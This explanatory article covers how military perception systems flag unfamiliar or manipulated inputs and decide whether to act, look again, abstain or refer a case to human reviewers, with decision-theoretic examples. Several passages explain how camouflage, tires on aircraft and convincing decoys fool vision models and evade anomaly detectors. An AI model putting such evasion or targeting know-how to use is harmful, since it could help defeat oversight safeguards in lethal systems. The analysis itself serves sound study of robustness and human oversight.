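# Anomaly detection and human handoff in military perception systems

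## How military perception systems handle inputs they do not trust

Military perception systems find and classify objects, such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Armed forces use them to sort surveillance footage, to suggest targets and, in some drones, to steer the last stretch of an attack. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed a full recognition chain for radar images as early as 1993, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The best-known program today is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Satellites add to the volume. The commercial satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*,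 an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Military perception systems now rely mainly on a neural network, here called the perception model. It learns from labeled examples and is reliable only on inputs that resemble them. An input unlike those examples is out-of-distribution, but the model will often label it anyway, sometimes with high confidence. Some systems therefore add an anomaly detector, which flags inputs as unfamiliar or possibly manipulated. After a flag, the system can carry on, take another look, abstain (give no classification or take no action), or refer the case to a human reviewer, a transfer known as the handoff.

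### One image, from sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a country road, and one frame shows a missile launcher parked beside some trees.

The camera turns light into pixel values, and the drone compresses the video and sends it on. Flagging bad input at this stage takes the least computation, because simple software can spot dead pixels, a washed-out exposure or missing data before any neural network runs.

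The perception model then draws a box around the launcher and attaches a label and a confidence score. Designers often split this job in two. In the vendor Sightline Intelligence's design, as summarized by the trade site Unmanned Systems Technology, a first network searches for regions of interest and is tuned to miss as little as possible, and a second network classifies those regions. The older radar chain similarly prescreens the whole scene quickly, examines it more closely to remove clutter, and only then classifies what remains. A low confidence score can itself serve as a flag, although Sightline warns that these scores express relative certainty and are not probabilities of being correct.

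The anomaly detector comes next. It can work from the raw image, the perception model's internal activity or the model's output. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues use this division in their survey of such components, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). If the detector scores only the boxes that the perception model has drawn, it cannot flag the launcher when the model misses it, because there is no box to score.

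A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, showed why this is necessary. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms judged each still separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and the analysts soon stopped using them. A tracker also gives the system another way to detect errors, because a "truck" that jumps 200 meters between frames, or turns into a boat, is probably an error. But smoothing across frames can also hide a warning. If the anomaly detector flags three frames out of thirty, someone must have decided beforehand whether to flag the whole track.

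Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, shows operators potential targets inside a yellow box. CSIS describes human analysts as responsible for validating the AI's labels. An analyst who disagrees with a label can flag it even if the software did not. It is unclear how often analysts do this under pressure. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, relays one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

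The engagement decision comes at the end of the chain. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where a human had been present. With Maven Smart System, computers were taking over three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. But when a computer replaces the human at any of these points, nobody there can raise a doubt, so the process depends more on whatever flags the software can raise.

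### Four causes of a suspicious input

An input can look wrong for at least four reasons, and each has occurred in recent military use.

- The environment has changed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms that US forces brought to the task were not adapted to Ukraine or to snow, as Manson explained in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). Engineers gathered new satellite imagery and retrained them, sometimes overnight.
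- The sensor is failing. On small US drone boats, sea spray on the lens could interrupt the software's ability to keep tracking a ship.
- The perception model never learned the object. Manson names tanks as another gap in those early Ukraine algorithms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, traces the problem to training data that came from the Middle East and Afghanistan.
- Someone has manipulated the input. In 2026 Russian forces began to paint trucks with zebra stripes. The paint "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'", the engineer Todd Humphreys said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Russia had earlier laid tires on the wings of parked bombers. A US Central Command technology official cited tires on wings as a classic way to give vision models trouble, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft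 With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Ferreira and colleagues group sensor faults with bad weather because both degrade the picture without changing its content. They also add a category between weather and novelty for known kinds of objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the model was trained on summer footage.

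It would be useful to know what caused a flag, because the remedies differ. A backup camera helps with a dirty lens but not with a vehicle that the model never learned. Retraining helps with snow, but only after somebody has collected pictures of snow. An enemy who has painted one truck to fool the system has probably painted others, so nearby detections that raised no flag are also worth rechecking.

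### Why the software often cannot name the cause

The simplest anomaly detectors compute a score s(x) for each input x, higher for more unusual inputs, and flag the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Because the score is a single number, snow, a smeared lens and a coat of paint can all produce the same one. A more elaborate design can compare several scores or use other sensors to make a reasonable guess at the cause. But the causes differ partly in how they arose and whether anyone intended them, which the image may not show.

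Snow on a launcher hides its edges and colors, which raises its anomaly score. Weather is the obvious explanation, but an overexposed camera can also make a launcher look white. The crew may also have shoveled snow over the vehicle to hide it, which would make the input manipulated even if the image looked the same as one taken after a snowfall. White vehicles all along the road would point to weather or the camera, and a second camera could rule out a fault in the first, but neither check shows what the crew intended.

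A perception model has no correct label for a new type of vehicle, so Ferreira and colleagues advise that the system's reaction should not depend on getting a better estimate later. Running the same model on another hundred frames will only produce more wrong labels or low scores. But an old truck with improvised armor welded on may get a similar anomaly score, and a different viewing angle could well be enough to identify it. The system therefore has to choose between looking again and asking a person before it knows whether the vehicle is a new type.

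The painted decoy is probably the worst of these cases. A decoy is a physical object or emission made to resemble something else, and both sides in Ukraine use them. A clumsy plywood launcher looks odd, so the anomaly detector flags it. A good one resembles the training images of real launchers, so the perception model labels it with confidence and the anomaly detector gives it a low score, even though neither has malfunctioned. Zebra paint, by contrast, makes a real truck look strange, which is what an anomaly detector is designed to catch, provided the perception model drew a box around the truck in the first place. Anomaly detection may therefore be useful against enemies who hide equipment but do little against those who imitate it.

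Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong answers. In an experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a small network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, with 79% accuracy, so it got about a fifth of the ordinary test images wrong. The experimenters then altered the brightness of 10,000 test images and compared two monitors. One used the network's own internal features, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The auto-encoder monitor was much better at detecting altered brightness, but that advantage did not carry over to detecting the classifier's mistakes. Small photographs of everyday things are very different from drone video, but the distinction applies there too, because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless and a perception model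 can fail on an ordinary one.

### Four responses, and the time they need

A system that proceeds treats the flag as information and carries on, perhaps with a mark beside the yellow box. Looking again means gathering more evidence, for example by flying another pass or switching to a thermal camera. This can defeat some camouflage. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) noted that the effect of the stripes depends partly on how the attacker combines ordinary and thermal sensors, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Abstaining uses no computing time, but its consequences vary enormously with the mission. Referring the input takes a reviewer's time, but a person would recognize a zebra-striped truck at a glance. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be and on the time left, which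 depends mostly on the mission.

Declining to label an uncertain object does the least harm in surveillance. The immediate loss is one label, and an analyst can often check the vehicle again an hour later.

The time available to decide varies more in offensive strikes. Planners may study a fixed building for days, whereas a mobile launcher can drive off while someone is still studying the image. During the early support for Ukraine, sometimes only seconds passed between an American detection and a Ukrainian response, according to Bateman and Manson. Even so, the attacker can usually choose not to fire. This may let the target escape, which can be a serious loss, but it does not itself cause a weapon to hit the wrong object.

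In air defense, waiting lets a real missile arrive. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2003 incident in which a US Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet and the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. Patriot ran on hand-written rules, not a neural network, so the case is not evidence about anomaly detectors, but the time pressure would be the same with any software in that role. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The exemption is hard to avoid, but it means the minimum would not apply where reviewers have the least time.

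The human's role determines what a handoff can do. With a human "in the loop", the system stops and waits for approval, so the person approving its actions can also handle referrals. With a human "on the loop", the system acts under supervision, and the person must intervene in time. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can correct the system in time, so a referral only leaves a record for later. US policy also has rules on when a weapon should seek operator input, but these rules only work if an operator can respond.

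### What is public about fielded systems

Outsiders know little about which military systems reject unfamiliar objects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, points out that much of the design detail is classified, and that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Palantir, a defense software company, is the main contractor for Maven Smart System. CSIS's account of the platform is among the most detailed in public, and it relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The safeguard it describes is human validation of AI labels. It doesn't mention an anomaly detector, so it is unclear whether Maven has one.

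The clearest public example comes from Sightline, which sells video-processing hardware and software for drones. Its January 2026 release added what the company calls out-of-distribution classification, a second check that "filters out" any object unlike what the model learned in training, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Releases Software Version 3.10.2 Supporting Edge-Based ISR* (2026). The company says this improves reliability in cluttered scenes, and a later Unmanned Systems Technology piece, *Sightline Intelligence Demonstrates OOD Classification for Automated Object Detection*, says it will reduce false positives. Neither piece gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a description of the test data, or names a military unit that uses the feature. These vendor claims are good evidence that the product is on sale but weak evidence of how well it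 works.

The phrase "filters out" implies that the software abstains, and the description does not mention referring anything to a human. One advertised benefit is a lower mental load for operators. An operator tired of false boxes around rocks and sheds probably wants this filtering. For an intelligence analyst, though, a vehicle that matches nothing in the training data could be the most interesting thing in the frame, and removing it without notice would reduce clutter but also make the system less informative.

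Researchers have started working on how drones should handle objects they do not recognize. *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (2025) criticizes methods that rely on a single uncertainty score, because they often confuse unknown objects with background clutter. It proposes sorting what a drone's camera picks up into known objects, unknown objects and background, so that the system can discard clouds without also discarding an unknown aircraft. Computing power does not seem to be the obstacle, since a related prototype in *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* (2025) ran at more than 20 frames per second on the kind of small computer that a drone can carry.

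Getting target recognition to work on a drone in the field has been harder. Manson reports that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US was developing. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but the effort to put them on several manufacturers' drones ran into late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and companies that preferred their own software. In Ukraine, remote operators still flew the battlefield drones as of July 2026, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

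### A running example: 10,000 detections a day

Real rates are secret or unpublished, so this example uses invented numbers. A surveillance network's perception model makes 10,000 detections a day. Each detection is one object that the tracker has followed across frames, so a truck filmed for a minute counts once rather than more than a thousand times. An adversary has manipulated 10 of the 10,000 detections, and the other 9,990 are normal. The anomaly detector flags 95% of manipulated inputs (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones (its false-alarm rate).

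Ten thousand detections a day is one every 8.6 seconds. Kraus recounts that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven to support Ukraine, passed on 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. People had judged these worth sending, so the number of raw detections was presumably much larger.

The example simplifies in two ways. It treats both rates as fixed, though a first snowfall could push the false-alarm rate well above 2% overnight. It also classifies every input as either manipulated or normal, so flagging a launcher under natural snow counts as a false alarm even if the analyst finds the flag useful.

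## When a machine should decide, wait or refer

The system has now given the launcher beside the road a label, a confidence score and perhaps a flag. Whether it should act on the label, look again or refer the case depends on the consequences of each choice. Statisticians solved the simplest form of this problem decades ago, and much of the later research deals with that form's unrealistic assumptions.

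### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a referral costs d. If the most likely class has probability p, labeling the object has an expected cost of 1 − p, because that is the chance of being wrong. Referring it costs d whatever the object turns out to be. So the system should refer when 1 − p > d, or equivalently when

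p < 1 − d.

If an error carries a loss of C instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − d/C. For example, if an error carries a loss of 20 and a referral a loss of 1, in any unit, such as minutes of an analyst's time, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. If the perception model gives the launcher label a probability of 90%, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the system should refer it, because a referral has a lower loss of 1.

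This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers err on 10% of referred cases, the expected loss from a referral rises to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the threshold falls to 1 − 3/20, or 85%. The system should then accept the launcher identified with 90% confidence without asking anyone. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know reviewers' error rate on referred cases, which may be much higher than on ordinary ones.

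Chow's rule also needs p to be the true probability, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. If labels given with 95% confidence are correct only 80% of the time, accepting one costs 4 on average instead of 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class works better. For example, a perception model that is overconfident about launchers but not about trucks could use a stricter threshold for launchers.

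### Wrongly striking and wrongly holding fire

A single error cost is too crude for a decision about firing. Let q be the probability that the object is a real target, S the cost of striking something that isn't one, H the cost of holding fire on something that is, and d the cost of a referral, including any harm from the delay. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − q)S, holding fire costs qH, and referring costs d. The cheapest choice is to

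- strike if q > 1 − d/S
- hold fire if q < d/H
- refer anything in between.

The table works this out for some invented costs.

| Situation | S | H | d | Hold fire below | Strike above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked launcher, quick review | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 99% |
| Parked launcher, slow review | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 95% |
| Possible incoming missile, quick review | 20 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 95% |
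| Possible incoming missile, slow review | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 50% |

As d, the loss from referring a case, increases, the band of referred cases narrows from both sides. The band disappears when d reaches SH/(S + H), and beyond that point the rule is to strike whenever q exceeds S/(S + H). For the possible missile, this means firing whenever the chance that it is real exceeds one in six. This threshold is sensible only if the values of S and H are. If the object could be a friendly jet, S should be far higher than 20, and raising it to 100 moves the threshold to 50%.

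### Coverage and selective risk

Many organizations would refuse to measure a wrongful strike and an analyst's time on the same scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyzes two ways to avoid doing so, both based on coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system decides itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate if all errors count equally. A designer can set the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk.

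Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's: compute the expected loss on each input, accept those below a cutoff and reject those above it. The approaches differ only in how they choose the cutoff. So even a commander who declines to say how much worse an error is than a referral implies an answer through the cutoff. If the reviewer is reliable, a 95% confidence threshold implies that an error is 20 times as bad as a referral.

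Suppose the perception model in the running example mislabels 500 of its 10,000 daily detections, and the system refers the 1,000 with the lowest confidence, so coverage is 90%. If those 1,000 include 350 of the errors, 150 errors remain among the 9,000 accepted labels, and selective risk falls from 5% to about 1.7%. If every error had lower confidence than every correct label, all 500 errors would be referred and selective risk would be zero.

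A classifier with overall accuracy a that ranked all its correct predictions above its wrong ones would reach 100% accuracy at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. Real classifiers often fall well short, and Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall the selective-classification gap. ASTRANet, for example, classifies the spectra of short-lived astronomical events such as supernovae. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy from 86.6% to 91.2%, while a perfect ranking would have raised it to 96.2%.

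Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Some inputs are ambiguous in themselves. At low resolution a launcher and a crane truck may produce the same pixels.
- The model may be too limited to learn the best available rule.
- The confidence scores may put inputs in the wrong order, so that some errors rank above correct answers.
- A small test set gives only a rough estimate of where the threshold should be.
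- Training may stop short of the best solution, or conditions in use may differ from those in training.

Recalibration, a common remedy for bad confidence scores, does little to reduce the gap. It adjusts the scores so that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but if it preserves their order, the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the most widely used method improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because their combined scores put the images in a better order. Recalibration is still worth doing for a system that follows Chow's rule, since a 95% threshold is only correct if labels with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. But it will hardly change which cases are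 referred if reviewers can take a fixed number, such as 1,000 a day.

The gap also widened when the experimenters corrupted the photographs, and when they tested a cancer-detection model on images from a different hospital system. Their analysis counts all errors equally and leaves rejecting out-of-distribution inputs to future work. A targeting system has to deal with unfamiliar objects, and some of its errors are worse than others, so the five-part account probably understates its difficulties.

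### Ambiguous objects and new ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, for example because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike the training data. More training data can help with novelty but often doesn't help with ambiguity. A million more pictures of distant trucks and launchers will not help a model tell them apart if the distinguishing parts are too small to see.

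An ordinary neural network classifier estimates how likely each label is given the input, but not how likely the input itself is. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore conclude that such models support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection.

A network's confidence can be badly misleading when an image may show something outside its training classes. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing a new kind of launcher, a 9% chance of showing a truck and a 1% chance of showing a tank. A network trained only on trucks and tanks has to divide all of the probability between those two. Because a truck is nine times as likely as a tank, even a perfectly trained network will assign 90% confidence to "truck", although the real chance of a truck is 9%.

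Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a fixed confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad in such cases. They also derive the best rule for handling both problems at once. In simplified notation, the system should reject an input x when

A(1 − p) + B · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > T.

Here p is the highest probability among the known classes, and the fraction compares how common inputs like x are among unfamiliar and familiar objects. The constants A, B and T depend on the costs, the share of unfamiliar inputs and how many rejections are acceptable. Setting B to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting A to zero gives a pure novelty detector. With both terms present, the rule can reject an input despite a high confidence score.

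The difficulty is that P_out, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, is unknown almost by definition. Narasimhan and colleagues approximate the fraction with existing novelty scores, or with a sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar data. An enemy can deliberately change P_out, so a sample from last month's battlefield may not resemble the inputs in the next attack.

An input can have low classification confidence without a high anomaly score. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* rejected some spectra for low confidence, and between 67% and 81% of them had anomaly scores below the alarm threshold, depending on how many it rejected. A system that referred only what its anomaly detector flagged would have missed most of these spectra.

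### Learning where the human is better

Assigning every referral a loss of 3, as in the example above, assumes that reviewers are equally good at everything. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed dropping that assumption, an approach it called learning to defer. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction itself, however uncertain it is. The paper shows that Chow-style rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input.

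*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule for the case in which all errors are equally serious and the expert's time is not counted. The model should defer when the expert's chance of being right on the input is at least as high as the model's top probability. Suppose the perception model is right 70% of the time on vehicles in night-time thermal images and analysts are right 60%. On vehicles half hidden by trees in daylight, the model is right 80% of the time and analysts 95%. Chow's rule with an 85% threshold would refer both groups. Learning to defer would refer only the half-hidden vehicles, even though the model is more confident about them.

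To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network alongside the ordinary classes. Training always rewards probability on the correct class, and on examples that the expert got right, it also rewards probability on "defer". The network thereby learns where the expert tends to succeed, based on past decisions. The expert may also have information that the network lacks, such as a report from a nearby unit, and the rule can use this as long as it affects how often the expert is right.

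The method needs a record of human decisions on cases whose true answer was later established. For a strike 50 kilometers behind the front, that answer may never be known. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further limits: its analysis assumes that conditions in use stay fixed, and it doesn't cover experts whose behavior changes or who are sometimes unavailable. A new shift of analysts could make the learned rule outdated. An attacker can also target the deferral rule, and *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) proposes training against worst-case attacks.

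Workload also affects when a machine should refer a case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models with a limited pool of experts, makes the penalty for deferring depend on the current queue. A referral might carry a penalty of 1 when an analyst is idle and 5 when forty cases are waiting. If an error carries a penalty of 20 and reviewers are reliable, that increase would lower Chow's threshold from 95% to 75%, so the system would accept more doubtful labels when it was busiest.

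If a model and its analysts are 97% accurate together, that alone doesn't show that deferring cases to the analysts improved accuracy. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing human and model on the same deferred cases. This is simple if the perception model records the label it would have given. Where that label is unavailable, they compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, though this measures the effect only near the threshold.

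### Looking again

Slowing down gives a machine time to gather more evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. The tester updates the odds after each observation and stops when they pass an upper or a lower limit, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance. If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

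Suppose the object beside the road is equally likely to be a launcher or a decoy, and the perception model reports "launcher" on 80% of looks at launchers and 20% of looks at decoys. One report of "launcher" raises the odds that the object is a launcher from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second independent report raises them to 16:1, or 94%, and a third to 64:1, or 98%. Passing the 95% threshold requires odds above 19:1, so the system needs three reports of "launcher", or three more "launcher" reports than "decoy" reports if some looks disagree. Because some looks do disagree, the test takes nearly five looks on average to reach a lead of three in either direction.

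The same costs determine whether another look is worthwhile. After one report of "launcher", accepting the label has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4, while referring it to the reviewers who err 10% of the time costs 3. If the system looks again, there is a 68% chance that the second report agrees with the first. In that case the probability of a launcher rises to 94% and the system accepts the label. If the reports disagree, the probability returns to 50% and the system refers the case. The expected cost of this plan is 1.76, before counting the look itself, which is 1.24 less than referring the case immediately. Another pass of the drone is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1.24 in fuel, exposure to enemy fire and the chance that the launcher drives away.

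All of this assumes that the looks are independent, but successive video frames are not. They share light, angle and camera, and a branch that hides the cab in one frame probably hides it in the next. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of any number of frames reduces the noise no more than averaging two independent looks would.

Good decoys are an even harder problem. Suppose that this camera and perception model respond to one decoy in ten exactly as they would to a real launcher. Then a decoy is at least a tenth as likely as a launcher to produce any given series of reports, however long. If the odds start even, the reports can never raise them above 10:1, or 91%, so the drone cannot reach the 95% threshold by circling longer.

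Software that wrongly assumes the reports are independent will still pass the threshold. After six reports of "launcher" in a row, it will compute odds of 4,096 to 1 that the label is correct. Repeated looks at a good decoy can therefore be worse than one look, because they greatly increase confidence while adding very little information. A look from a different sensor helps more, unless the decoy also imitates what that sensor measures.

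### What caution costs under attack

Abstaining more often can help a classifier resist manipulated inputs, but *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that there is a tradeoff between nominal error and adversarial error. Nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of manipulated inputs that it mislabels without abstaining. The tradeoff exists wherever the designer places the abstain region, the set of inputs on which the classifier gives no answer.

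In the proof, the classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed while the abstain region grows. Nominal error rises because some ordinary inputs that used to be labeled correctly now get no label, and adversarial error falls because some manipulated inputs that used to be labeled wrongly also get none. A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero and a nominal error of 100%. Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in four classifiers of handwritten digits as they raised the confidence required for an answer.

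The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since nominal error counts every abstention as a failure. If a reviewer resolves the case correctly a minute later, the abstention has added only a minute of work. The theorem also compares a region only with a larger one that contains it. A better-placed region of similar size can improve robustness at the same nominal error, as the paper's one-dimensional example shows. Nominal error rises only if some ordinary inputs fall in the added region, so anomaly detectors are useful to the extent that manipulated inputs lie where ordinary ones seldom do.

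*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain when an adversary may insert any number of inputs into its data stream. Abstaining counts as an error only if the input is genuine. Building on work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, Heinzler proves limits on the expected number of wrong predictions and abstentions on genuine inputs for certain simple classes of problem, even though nobody tells the learner which inputs the adversary inserted. But the learner receives the correct label after every input, which a surveillance network rarely would.

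Both analyses treat abstaining on a manipulated input as harmless, which is reasonable for a self-driving car that can hand control to its driver. It is less reasonable for a drone that hunts launchers, because a crew that paints its vehicle to avoid a strike succeeds if the system abstains and nobody reviews the case in time.

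## Whether confidence scores fall when conditions change

The thresholds in the previous section only work if labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. When a change in conditions, such as snow, makes the perception model less accurate, its confidence usually falls somewhat, but often by much less than its accuracy. If confidence fell by the same amount, the system would refer more cases to human reviewers, who would catch many of the extra errors.

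### How a network produces a confidence score

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a raw score z for each class. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

If the raw scores are 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for tank, the launcher gets 94%. The confidence score is the highest of the three percentages.

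The formula doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training data. Confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores, and an unfamiliar image can produce large differences. Doubling all three raw scores, for example, raises the launcher's confidence to 99.7%. Glare or fresh paint could have that effect by strengthening the edges the network responds to, even if no training image looked similar. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it only rewards good outputs on the training images.

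Many object detectors score each class separately between 0 and 1. All the scores can therefore be low when an object fits none of the classes, but an unfamiliar object may still get a high score.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented detections on a snowy day.

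| Average confidence | Detections | Share correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 80% | 15 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 100 | 65% | 5 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 12.5 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.125. The first two groups are overconfident and the third is underconfident, but the measure counts gaps in either direction.

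A perception model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help decide which labels a person should check. If a model gave every label 75% confidence and was right 75% of the time, its calibration error would be zero, but its scores wouldn't show which labels were more likely to be wrong. In object detection, calibration error also covers only the boxes the model draws, so it doesn't count a launcher that the model misses.

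Researchers also have to decide which predicted boxes count as correct. The usual test divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and requires a ratio of at least 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this test works badly for people in infrared drone images. Moving a 4-by-12-pixel box two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically reduces the ratio to 0.30, so the box fails even though it is still on the person. Among boxes that failed the usual test and had no other person nearby to confuse the matching, 84% passed an alternative test based on distance. A published calibration error for small, distant targets may therefore depend heavily on the test used.

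### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognizer. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a different sensor pointed almost straight down. The program was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

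This evidence is thin because it consists of one official's remarks, which include neither the number of images nor a definition of confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the effect of the angle alone is unknown. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original account describes only a test.

Even so, a referral rule can fail badly with numbers like these. If every label had 90% confidence, the 85% threshold from the earlier example with fallible reviewers would accept them all. With errors costing 20, the expected cost of each accepted label would be 2 based on its confidence. With 75% of the labels wrong, the real expected cost would be 0.75 × 20 = 15, five times the cost of a referral. A 95% threshold would have referred these labels, but not if their confidence had been 96%.

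The testers knew they had changed the sensor, so a simple rule that refers everything from an untested sensor or angle to a human could have caught the problem without a confidence score. Spot-checking ten labels would probably have worked too. A model that is right 90% of the time gets five or fewer of ten labels right in about 0.2% of such checks, compared with 98% for a model that is right 25% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop in accuracy would require checking many more labels.

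### Four remedies and what they assume

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a constant, T. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on a set of labeled images. With T = 2, the launcher's 94% becomes 74%. The method assumes that the model will be as overconfident in use as it was on those images. Because T is the same for every input, a value fitted to images taken on clear days applies the same correction in snow.

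Dropout sampling runs an image through the network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It assumes that the outputs will vary when the image is unfamiliar. If every run gives an unfamiliar vehicle the same wrong label, the variation stays low and the system has no warning.

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. If three networks give "launcher" 95% and two give it 20%, the average is 65% and the system refers the case to a human. The method relies on the networks making different mistakes when the input is unfamiliar. But networks trained on the same images have the same gaps, so five networks trained only on side views of launchers may all make the same mistake with an overhead view.

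Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a single confidence score. Developers take perhaps 1,000 labeled images held out from training and calculate how poorly the true label fits each one, for example as 1 minus the model's probability for that label. They choose a cutoff that about 90% of these values fall below. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The system could accept an image whose set contains only "launcher" and refer an image to a person if its set contains "launcher" and "truck".

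Conformal prediction guarantees that its sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the network is. But as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, the guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Weather breaks this assumption because it persists, so images from an hour of snow are not a random draw from a year of calibration images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a weaker guarantee still holds, but it depends on how far apart the two distributions are, which nobody knows in practice.

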